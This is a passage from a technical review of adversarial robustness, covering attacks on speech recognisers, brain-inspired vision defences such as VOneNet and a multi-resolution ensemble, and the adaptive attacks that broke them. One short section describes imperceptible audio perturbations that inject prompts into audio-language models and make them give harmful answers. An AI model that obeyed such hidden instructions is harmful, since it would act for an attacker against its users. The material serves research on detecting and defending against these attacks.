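Whisper small, which is similar in size to the SpeechBrain recogniser, made far fewer errors under random noise but almost as many under attack, so the varied training data helped only with random noise. Larger Whisper models resisted attacks better, but an attack with a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy still caused the largest model slightly more errors than random noise with the same energy as the speech.

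Olivier and Raj also added random noise to every recording before recognition, a crude analogue of the neural noise that might protect people. For the second-smallest Whisper model, this cut the error rate under the weaker attack from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised it on clean speech from 3.4% to 9.6%.

Adversarial training seems to work better until the attack changes form. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained versions of Whisper small on English speech. PGD perturbations added to the waveform gave an error rate of 61% in the original model and 8% to 10% in the trained ones, compared with about 6% on clean speech. But another attack on the waveform raised the trained models' error rates to between 30% and 39%. All the perturbations were computed on the original model, so these are transfer results and probably overstate how well the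 defences work.

Liao and colleagues then changed the recordings in a way the training had not covered. They used another network to produce a description of the speech, altered that description, and turned it back into sound. Error rates in the adversarially trained models jumped to between 67% and 71%. A recording rebuilt like this can differ from the original at many points in the waveform and still sound the same. A limit on added noise doesn't describe such changes well, so robustness within that limit gives little protection against them.

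Ten people who listened to the same altered recordings judged 86% of them indistinguishable from the originals. Their transcripts had a word error rate of 5.47%, close to Whisper small's 4.75% on clean speech. This is one of the clearest recent gaps between people and a recogniser, because both transcribed the altered speech and even the adversarially trained models failed. Masking is unlikely to explain all of the gap, since the change is in the speech itself rather than in a faint sound beside it. The comparison has the usual limitation that nobody computed the changes to mislead people.

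Filtering did not make Whisper as robust as human listeners. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Wong, 2025) suggests removing high frequencies to defend against a short added sound that makes Whisper stop transcribing early. Liao and colleagues tried a similar filter on their altered speech, and Whisper small still got 68% of words wrong.

Other current systems have the same weakness. Xie and colleagues raised the error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, another widely used recogniser, from about 2% to 35.6% with perturbations 20 dB below the speech. They computed the perturbations in real time, before the affected words were spoken. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) examined networks that clean up noisy speech for people to listen to. Perturbations hidden by masking made all four networks tested produce unintelligible sound. Audio experts took part in the listening tests,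 transcribing recordings and judging which of two samples matched a third.

Audio-language models take in sound directly and answer questions or follow spoken instructions, so a perturbation can change what they do as well as what they transcribe. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) studied 13 of these models, using perturbations shaped to sound like a room's natural echo. The method relies on people tolerating a familiar distortion even when they can hear it.

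In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025), altered recordings of harmless phrases led such models to give harmful answers. Five people each listened to 66 of the recordings and correctly identified the spoken words all 330 times. Because they made no errors, the test can't show whether the changes made the speech any harder to understand. The listeners may also have noticed something odd about the sound while still identifying the words.

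## Networks built with parts of the visual system

Dompteur copied one limit of the ear and left the rest of the recogniser unchanged. Several groups have similarly added a part that imitates the eye or the visual cortex to an ordinary image classifier. They reason that evolution has already produced a stable way to represent images, so engineers can copy parts of the visual system without first working out what makes it stable. Sceptics can reply that the gains are smaller than those from adversarial training, and are largest for perturbations far below the usual size limits. The gains may also come from noise or blur, which engineers can add without studying brains.

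### An artificial primary visual cortex

The main example is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) described in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They first measured how well each of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing, and how accurate each network was under very small white-box perturbations. The correlation between the two measures was 0.85, and still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks, which predicted V1 responses better than any of the others.

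The team then replaced the first layers of several ordinary networks with a fixed model of V1, the VOneBlock. It processes an image in four steps:

1. **Filtering.** At each of 56 × 56 positions, the block applies 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, and it responds most to image detail with the same direction and stripe width. The designers drew the filters' directions, stripe widths and sizes at random from published measurements of monkey neurons.
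2. **Simple cells.** Half of the filters pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. They respond only when light and dark fall in the right places.
3. **Complex cells.** Each of the others combines two copies of its filter whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the copies respond with $a$ and $b$, the output is $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$. Stripes that slip out of line with one copy come into line with the other, so their exact position matters little.
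4. **Noise.** The block adds a random number to each response $r$, giving $r + \sqrt{r}\,z$, where $z$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the noise therefore equals the response, roughly as in real neurons.

The block scales its responses to match those of V1 neurons, which average 0.324 spikes over 25 milliseconds. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, well above the response. Quadrupling the response only doubles the noise. No single unit is reliable, so the later layers have to combine the responses of many units. Those layers learn from ImageNet in the usual way, with the noise switched on during both training and use.

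### Gains at each budget

To account for the noise, Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step of their PGD attack. They also used a smooth approximation of neural noise, because real spike counts are whole numbers and would have prevented them from computing a usable gradient.

The main network, VOneResNet50, scored 61.9% at an L∞ budget of 1/1020 and 30.3% at 1/255. At L2 budgets of 0.15 and 0.6, it scored 65.3% and 44.3%. When the sum of all the changes was limited to 40 and 160, it scored 64.2% and 40.4%. The table compares its average across these six budgets with those of two other versions of ResNet50. The common corruptions include blur, fog and random noise.

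| Network | Clean photographs | Average under the six attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| VOneResNet50 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

These budgets are small. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the picture as an ordinary image file would round it away. A change of 1/255 is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, at which VOneResNet50 did little better than guessing. The ordinary network did about as badly at 1/255, so the front end let the network withstand changes about four times as large.

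Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneResNet50 beat the best existing defences by about three points on a score that averages attacks and corruptions. Its lead came from the corruptions, as the adversarially trained network did slightly better under attack, losing 10 points from its clean accuracy compared with 21 for VOneResNet50. Dapello and colleagues accept that adversarial training is the strongest defence against the attacks it trains for. VOneNet keeps more accuracy on clean photographs and avoids the heavy computation that adversarial training requires.

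The gain against small perturbations seems to be real. At 1/255, a stronger attack with 128 gradient samples per step and a better step size reduced accuracy from about 29% to 26%. Running it for 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by another half a point. The ordinary network scored 0.8%.

### What the noise contributes

The designers tested which parts of the block mattered by removing or altering them one at a time and retraining the network. The table gives the resulting change in percentage points.

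| Change to the VOneBlock | Under attack | Common corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter properties drawn uniformly, not from monkey data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without noise, accuracy under attack drops to about 20.5%, only four percentage points above the ordinary network. Basing the filters on monkey measurements made no detectable difference under attack, since a version with filters sampled evenly from the same ranges did just as well.

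Dapello and colleagues also tested the same noise alone, adding it after the first layers of an ordinary ResNet50, and got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. The full improvement evidently depends on combining the filters with the noise.

The noise hinders the attacker, but training with it also makes the later layers more tolerant of changes in their input. The researchers trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off for both the attack and the test. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, even though the attacker had exact gradients.

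VOneNets with and without noise predict the responses of V1 neurons about equally well, but differ greatly in robustness. This weakens the correlation that inspired the design. Resemblance to V1, at least as the team measured it, therefore cannot explain the network's robustness.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the visual processing before V1. It also removes VOneNet's noise, which makes sense for common corruptions because VOneNet was slightly more robust to them without it.

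Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at a standard perturbation limit of 8/255. They attached it to a small network and compared it with a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters derived from mathematics instead of monkey data, to which they added noise of the same strength everywhere.

| System | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
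|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters with neural noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering transform with weak plain noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform with stronger plain noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Scattering transform without noise | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

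The VOneBlock was 9.5% accurate under PGD, no better than guessing among ten classes. If tested only with AutoAttack, it would have ranked above adversarial training. PGD was the stronger attack on every system that used noise, so a standard test such as AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of a randomised defence.

With weak noise, the scattering transform had more than twice the VOneBlock's robust accuracy and similar clean accuracy. Its filters are also striped patches of various sizes and directions, so the result suggests that copying the details from monkeys is unnecessary, but it doesn't count against the general design of V1. With stronger noise, the transform's accuracy under attack came within two points of adversarial training's, but its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. The comparison used a three-layer network on tiny pictures, whereas VOneNet was designed for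 larger photographs.

### How noise can make a network stable

A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of the VOneNet paper remained "somewhat skeptical" because nobody had clearly explained why the front end helped. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*. They made 50 perturbed versions of each of 100 photographs and tracked the responses through the layers of several networks. The responses to the versions of one photograph form a cloud of points, and a wide cloud means that small changes to the picture have large effects inside the network.

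In an adversarially trained ResNet50, the cloud stayed about the same width from layer to layer, so small changes remained small. In VOneResNet50 the cloud widened, as it did in an ordinary network, so VOneNet must get its robustness in another way.

A noisy network also produces a cloud of responses when it is shown the same clean photograph many times. If the perturbation is small, the responses to the attacked photograph fall mostly inside this clean cloud. The later layers have learned to give the right answer anywhere in the clean cloud, so they usually get the attacked photograph right too.

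This protection weakens against larger attacks because small shifts add up across units, as in the earlier example of 1,000 neural sites. If an attack shifts each response by a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise, the clean and attacked responses overlap by 96% for a single unit, but by only 11% for 1,000 units with independent noise. The VOneBlock has 1.6 million units, so the combined effect of shifting many of them in a harmful direction soon exceeds the noise. This fits VOneNet's large gains at 1/1020 and almost none at 4/255.

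More noise would widen the clean cloud and cover larger attacks, but it would also make the clouds of different photographs overlap. Dapello and colleagues found this trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images in their noisy networks.

They found similar effects in hearing. They trained networks to recognise which of 793 words a person said in the middle of a two-second recording, and added noise to the output of a simulated inner ear. A moderate amount of noise made the networks most robust. Training with noise helped even when they turned it off for the test, and leaving it on helped more.

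In the visual networks, noise of constant strength worked about as well as noise that grew with the response. Su and Kempe found the opposite for the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10, where constant noise left almost no accuracy under PGD. The two teams used different noise levels and very different budgets, so the results do not settle whether the pattern of noise in real neurons has any special value. They do make it plausible that neural noise helps people ignore very small perturbations, though by the same reasoning it should protect them much less against larger ones.

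### Sampling a picture as the retina does

The eye's light-sensitive cones are densest at the centre of gaze and sparser towards the edges. V1 processes each part of the scene at several scales. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) tested both properties without adding noise.

The "retinal" network received a picture resampled densely near a chosen fixation point and sparsely far from it. The "cortical" network took four square crops around the fixation point, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, and resized them all to 40 × 40 pixels. The smallest crop kept fine detail, and the largest gave a blurred view of the surroundings. Each crop went through its own branch of the network, and a final layer combined the results. Both networks used a random fixation point for each training picture. At test time, each network averaged its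 scores over five fixed points, one in the middle and one near each corner.

The two baselines were an ordinary network and a network that averaged its scores over five ordinary crops. On clean ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network scored 59.5%, the five-crop network 61.3%, the retinal network 62.9% and the cortical network 56.3%.

At L∞ budgets up to 0.02, or about five brightness steps, the two designs matched or beat the better baseline, by up to 30 percentage points depending on the attack and the dataset. These budgets include the usual one for ImageNet, so the gains extend to larger perturbations than VOneNet's. But most of the experiments used ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, which are much easier to tell apart than all 1,000. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better throughout, and both designs' accuracy had fallen to roughly 0% at a budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps.

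Vuyyuru and colleagues tested whether blur or lost detail could explain the gains. For the retinal network, they shrank pictures evenly and enlarged them again, which discards detail without favouring the centre. This made robustness worse, so the uneven sampling seems to matter. They suggest that uneven sampling leads the network to learn larger features.

Blur explains more of the cortical network's advantage. Blurring the pictures helped an ordinary network a little, and using only the largest crop, which was shrunk, helped more, but neither matched the complete design. Splitting a network into branches without giving them different scales did not help. Combining several scales therefore helped beyond the effect of blur.

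The team also looked for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none:

- With a very large budget, PGD reduced every network's accuracy to 0%.
- PGD with several steps always did at least as much damage as a single step.
- White-box attacks beat transfer attacks and an attack that does not use gradients.
- Running PGD for up to 1,000 steps barely lowered accuracy further.

The five fixation points stayed the same during the test, so randomness could not have hidden the gradient either. This is better evidence than there was for most early defences. A later classifier took the idea of viewing a picture at many resolutions much further.

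Vuyyuru and colleagues looked at some of the adversarial pictures and had the impression that the perturbations became visible at about the size where their designs stopped helping. They speculate that the mechanisms in these designs help people with small perturbations, and that a separate mechanism, similar to an anomaly detector, handles larger ones. They did not test this on people.

The retina may sample the visual field unevenly to save space in the brain rather than to make vision robust. In *FOVI*, which describes a system that gives current vision models a retina-like input, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) estimate that V1 would be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its actual length, if it gave the whole visual field as much space as it gives the centre. If uneven sampling evolved for this reason, any robustness it provides is a side effect. This possibility weakens the case for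 copying the visual system part by part, because a part can be essential to sight without making it more stable.

### What peripheral vision and robust networks discard

Like Dompteur, an image classifier can gain stability by discarding information. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether robust networks discard the same information as human peripheral vision, which keeps the general texture of each region but loses the exact arrangement of its details.

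They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network's second-to-last layer responded almost as it did to a particular photograph. They did this with an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. For comparison, they used images from an established model of peripheral vision that preserves local texture.

Twelve people looked straight ahead while images appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from the centre of their gaze. In one task, they saw three images in turn and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the centre and chose which of two images in the periphery matched it.

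The ordinary network's images looked nothing like the photographs, so people could easily tell them apart at every distance. People's accuracy with the robust network's images fell as the images moved outwards, and reached chance slightly beyond 30 degrees. Accuracy for the texture images fell in much the same way.

The similarity is suggestive, but the researchers had adjusted the texture model so that its images were about as distorted as the robust network's, which made some agreement between the two likely from the start. People only judged whether images matched, and did not name objects or see adversarial perturbations. The experiment shows that a robust network discards some of the same detail as peripheral vision, but not that peripheral vision makes people robust. People usually identify objects by looking directly at them, and when viewed that way, the robust network's images look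 clearly different from the originals.

### Training on recordings from the brain

Engineers can also train a network to respond more like a brain, instead of designing a part by hand. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) tried this with mice in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex while the mice viewed photographs. Single responses were very noisy, so the researchers fitted models to them and used the models' predictions to calculate how similarly the neurons responded to the two images in each of millions of pairs. They then trained classifiers with an extra penalty that increased when the neurons responded alike to two pictures but the network did not, or the reverse.

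The resulting networks were more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks, but the tests used small greyscale pictures. Mice also see far less sharply than people. Dapello and colleagues compared this approach with VOneNet and pointed out that using mouse data does not clearly show which property of the mouse cortex improves robustness.

Later work suggests that the network may not need mouse neural data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reports that a similar penalty improved robustness with target similarities calculated from the images' pixels. A natural explanation is that an image and its adversarial version have almost the same pixels, so a penalty that keeps the network's responses to similar images close together discourages it from amplifying small changes. The mouse data may have worked for the same reason.

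In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) matched networks to recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of vision. This improved both adversarial robustness and agreement with human behaviour. Even a perfect match might not make networks more robust than adversarial training already does, because the IT sites that Guo and colleagues attacked were slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks.

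The evidence from other kinds of recording is modest. According to *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), earlier studies had not shown whether imitating the brain could significantly improve adversarial robustness on complex natural images. Another team trained networks on human brain waves, which scalp electrodes can pick up, and gave the result in its title, *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024).

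### A retinal filter that hid the gradient

In the retina, neighbouring light-sensitive cells have direct electrical connections, called gap junctions. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, built a filter that imitates them and placed it in front of three ordinary classifiers. Each pixel drives one simulated cell, whose voltage $V_i$ follows

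$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}}(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Here $c$ sets how quickly the voltage can change, and $I_i$ is the current that light produces at that pixel. The first term on the right returns the cell to its resting voltage $E_L$. The sum covers the neighbouring cells $j$. Current flows in from neighbours with a higher voltage and out to those with a lower one, which brings their voltages closer together and smooths the picture. The simulation lasts 300 milliseconds, and the classifier receives each cell's peak voltage.

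The three classifiers scored 47.5%, 68.4% and 43.6% on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures under a 30-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.03, or nearly 8/255. When Yue and colleagues added random black and white pixels to the training pictures, the scores rose to 83.1%, 69.1% and 85.0%. The ordinary classifiers scored about 89% without any attack.

But these attacks did not take the filter into account, because the researchers computed each perturbation on the classifier alone and only then passed the altered picture through the filter. With the extra training noise, two of the three classifiers also did better under PGD than under a single-step attack with half the budget. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, and Vuyyuru and colleagues had checked their own networks for it.

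Yue and colleagues later rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network so that gradients could pass through it. Both attacks then succeeded. They concluded that the filter probably masks the gradient, which makes successful attacks harder to find but doesn't prevent them.

They suggest that the hurdle might still protect a living visual system, because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need such a pathway. Guo and colleagues did without one by taking their gradients from a network fitted to a monkey's neurons.

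## A many-resolution classifier modelled on eye movements, and how it failed

In 2024, a classifier inspired by human eye movements seemed as robust on small photographs as the best adversarially trained networks, without any adversarial training. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) used several scales to view each picture, as Vuyyuru and colleagues had in their fixation-based networks, and added random movement, noise and a vote among the network's own layers. Within months, an adaptive attack removed most of the apparent robustness.

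### What labelled pictures leave out

In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's account, people classify objects by some function in the brain that nobody can write down, so engineers convey it to a network through labelled examples, each a fixed grid of pixels. The function that the network learns matches the human one on new photographs and under random noise, but it differs on other inputs, and an attacker deliberately looks for those. They can be too rare for random testing to find and still lie close to every photograph.

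In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment*, Fort (2024) disagrees with researchers who think that an attacker with the brain's gradients could make a person mistake a slightly altered cat for a rocket. He believes that "no such perturbations exist in general", which is the strongest form of the first premise of the argument from human perception. He also objects to adversarial training, because he thinks it corrects a network's mistakes one at a time and so cannot keep up as pictures get larger and classes more numerous.

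### Does a readable attack mean a robust network?

The 2024 design is based on what its inventors call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, that a network will be robust if the perturbations that fool it typically look meaningful to people. Most earlier evidence was for the converse, that robust networks are interpretable. Tsipras and colleagues had found recognisable features in the gradients of robust networks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. But even if every robust network has such gradients, other networks may have them without being robust.

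Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether perceptually aligned gradients make a classifier robust, as the hypothesis requires. They trained classifiers on unperturbed pictures, with a penalty that pushed the gradient for each class towards changes that should make a picture look more like that class. The best ResNet-18 trained this way scored 24.0% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 37.6% for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the scores were 8.2%, 0% and 14.6%. With only 5,000 training pictures from another dataset, the method beat adversarial training by 43.5% to 28.3% at 4/255. A stronger penalty made the attacks more readable and the network more robust.

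Readable gradients therefore seem to bring some robustness. But the CIFAR-10 network's score fell to 1.9% at 16/255, and all these figures are upper bounds from a fixed set of attacks.

One of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own demonstrations is also awkward for their hypothesis. They attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, using a perturbation built as a sum of pictures of every size from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. They adjusted all the pictures at once, with random shifts and noise. The attack produced recognisable pictures of the target classes, even though nobody had made the classifiers robust. What a perturbation looks like therefore depends on how the attacker searches as well as on the network, and finding a meaningful perturbation doesn't rule out a meaningless one that works better.

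### Four copies of every picture

People never see a perfectly still image, because their eyes make tiny involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, of about 2 to 100 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). At the centre of gaze the eye resolves about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jump moves the image by a distance the eye can resolve. Larger eye movements bring an object in and out of the sharp centre, which changes its apparent blur and colour. The usual explanation for microsaccades is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, but did not test this on people.

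Their classifier imitates all this within a single input:

1. It takes a 32 × 32 picture and makes three smaller copies, of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels.
2. It enlarges the small copies back to 32 × 32, which leaves them blurred.
3. It shifts each of the four pictures at random by up to three pixels in each direction, adds random noise, and slightly changes the contrast and colour.
4. It stacks the four, so that each position has 12 values instead of 3, and a network classifies the whole stack at once.

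The paper gives the standard deviation of the noise as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, roughly three to six times the attacker's budget of 8/255.

The network was a ResNet152 already trained on ImageNet, with a new first layer to accept 12 values and a new last layer for the new classes. The researchers then trained it briefly on CIFAR pictures in very small steps. Larger steps could give equally good clean accuracy but much less robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

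The coarse copies restrict what an attacker can do. Suppose each value in the 4 × 4 copy is the average of an 8 × 8 block of the original. If each pixel in the block goes up or down at random by eight brightness steps, the changes mostly cancel and the average moves by about one step. If all 64 pixels move the same way, the average moves by the full eight. An attacker therefore needs broad, even changes to alter the coarse copies much, and people are more likely to notice such changes. This is probably part of why attacks on the network look meaningful. But the network also receives the full-size copy, so fine detail can still affect its answer.

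### A vote among the layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next froze an ordinary ResNet152 and trained a linear classifier on the activity of each layer, which gave them a separate prediction from every layer. When they attacked the network's final answer at 8/255, only the predictions from the last few layers changed. If the attack changed the final answer from "dog" to "car", the predictions from most earlier layers were still "dog". They then attacked individual layers. Each attack cut accuracy at the targeted layer to 0% but did much less damage at other layers. The layers fell into three rough groups: early, middle and late.

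They took this as a sign that the layers could protect one another. But an attack computed on one layer and tried on another is a transfer attack within a single network. Its failure doesn't show whether one perturbation could fool many layers at once if the attacker targeted all of them from the start.

To combine the layers' answers, they needed a rule that one badly fooled layer could not dominate. They drew on the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Their rule, CrossMax, takes the score $z_{ic}$ that predictor $i$ gives to class $c$ and proceeds in three steps:

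$$z'_{ic} = z_{ic} - \max_{k} z_{ik}, \qquad z''_{ic} = z'_{ic} - \max_{j} z'_{jc}, \qquad y_c = \operatorname{median}_i \, z''_{ic}$$

It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class, and finally takes the median for each class. The class with the highest median wins. Suppose that three predictors score a picture of a dog, and an attacker has fooled one of them completely:

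| Predictor | Raw scores (dog, car) | After subtracting each predictor's maximum | After subtracting each class's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (5, 1) | (0, −4) | (0, −4) |
| Second | (4, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Attacked | (0, 30) | (−30, 0) | (−30, 0) |
| Combined | Average (3, 11): car | | Median (0, −2): dog |

The attacked predictor's score of 30 determines the result when the scores are averaged, but it counts no more than any other score in the median. The class subtraction changes nothing here because both classes already have a maximum of 0. A plain median of the raw scores would also have given "dog".

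With ten separately trained networks and a budget of 4/255, using both subtractions raised robust accuracy from 4% to 22%. Using only the first left it at 4%, and using only the second, or both in reverse order, lowered it to 0%. When combining the layers of one network, the researchers replaced the median with one of the highest scores for each class, usually the third-highest, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.

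### The reported robustness

The table gives results for networks with no adversarial training, attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255 by a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. The last row gives the best results on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time.

| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four copies | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
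| Vote among its layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Vote among three stages of one training run | 91.1% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| Vote among three layer-voting networks | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Best adversarially trained network | – | 73.7% | – | 42.7% |

Adding a little adversarial training raised the best scores to 78.1% and 51.3%. Fort estimated that the method needed 100 to 1,000 times less computation than competing methods.

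These scores are less reliable than they look. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test pictures, so chance could typically move them by about four points. The paper also lists lower scores after the second of the two attacks. The best system then scored 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-100 score is below the leaderboard's. The higher scores apparently come from showing the attacked pictures to the classifier again with new random noise, which can lead it to classify some of them correctly.

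Voting among three networks, saved after the last three passes through the training pictures in a single run, increased robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 27 points. This should also have raised doubts, because the networks' weights were probably very similar, and a perturbation that fools one should usually fool the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found the gain somewhat surprising. A more natural explanation is that voting made the attack less effective.

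In one check for gradient masking, they replaced the second-highest score in CrossMax with a plain average, using a lightly adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if the robustness had come from masking. But the network still used the random noise and both subtractions, so most of the obstacles to the attack remained.

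### The adaptive attack and its error

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) designed attacks specifically for this defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break many earlier defences. The version they examined had an apparent robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Their adaptive attacks cut these figures to 11% and 14%.

Those numbers come from a corrected version of the report. The first version, from November 2024, put robust accuracy near zero based on an attack that exceeded its own size limit. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's picture instead of the original. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and found a largest change of about 15.8/255 after two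 rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than half the brightness range. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days.

With the limit enforced, Fort measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a figure he called preliminary. He used a stronger model with all 54 layers of the ResNet152, whereas the attackers had worked from a simpler public demonstration. The two results may both be right, but neither supports the original claim, since 20% is less than half of 48%.

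The correction also changes the conclusion about the defence, because near-zero accuracy would have meant that the whole effect was a hurdle. The 14% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 1% and an ordinary network scores about 0% at this budget, suggests that the design did make some pictures harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, the remaining 11% is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Why noise and voting hid the gradients

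PGD works well when the loss changes smoothly, because the slope at one point then predicts the effect of a short step. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues found that this defence has a spiky loss surface. On such a surface, the slope may point up a narrow spike at one step and in a different direction at the next.

The random shifts are one cause of misleading gradients. Each copy can move to 7 × 7 = 49 whole-pixel positions, so four copies that move independently have about 5.8 million combinations, each with a somewhat different gradient, even before noise is added. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many random draws to attack earlier defences, but this takes a lot of computation, because cutting the random error tenfold requires about 100 draws at every step. Su and Kempe had already found AutoAttack too weak against classifiers that add noise.

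CrossMax hides the gradient even without randomness. In the example above, the combined score for "dog" is exactly 0, because the first two predictors rank dog highest and subtracting a top score from itself leaves 0. Small changes to the picture leave the combined score at 0, so its gradient is 0. The combined score for "car" depends only on the gap between the second predictor's two scores. The gradient therefore contains no information about how to fool the first predictor, although a perturbation that weakened both predictors would be more reliable. With dozens of layers, most contribute nothing to the gradient at any moment, and a small change to the picture can change which ones do.

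Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching and described it as a cat-and-mouse game, since the predictor that decides a class's score changes as the attacker tries to raise that score. The switching makes an effective perturbation harder to find but does not make any of the predictors more stable. An attacker can often get around it by computing the perturbation on a smoother substitute, such as a plain average of all the predictors, and then testing it on the real vote.

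A vote can still give some protection, because the attacker has to fool several predictors with one perturbation. How much it gives depends on whether the same perturbation works on all of them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models connected to several image networks were only as robust as the weakest network. Those systems combine networks without CrossMax, so the result is only a reason not to assume that using more networks gives more robustness.

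### Readable perturbations after the defence failed

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's attacks on their network still produced striking pictures. With a very large budget of 128/255, one attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle of the fruit, and another turned a white cloud into snow on a mountain. Attacks that started from plain grey produced an apple that an ordinary ResNet152 and an adversarially trained network also classified as an apple. When either of those two networks was attacked instead, only the attacked network classified the resulting pictures as the intended object. The many-resolution network had evidently learned something in common with other networks and with people.

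The adaptive attack does not undermine this evidence, but the hypothesis built on it looks weak. Attacks on the network looked meaningful even though most of its apparent robustness was an illusion. Fairly robust networks do not always produce readable pictures, either. In later work with Fort on the geometry of classes, Salvatore and colleagues found only noise-like pictures for a CIFAR-10 network with 43% robust accuracy.

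Fort raised a different objection to the scores, arguing that some successful attacks change what a picture shows and should not count as failures of the classifier. In a November 2024 lecture, he showed the audience two pictures that had fooled his classifier within the 8/255 limit and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the classifier had. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues had earlier made the same argument with much larger perturbations.

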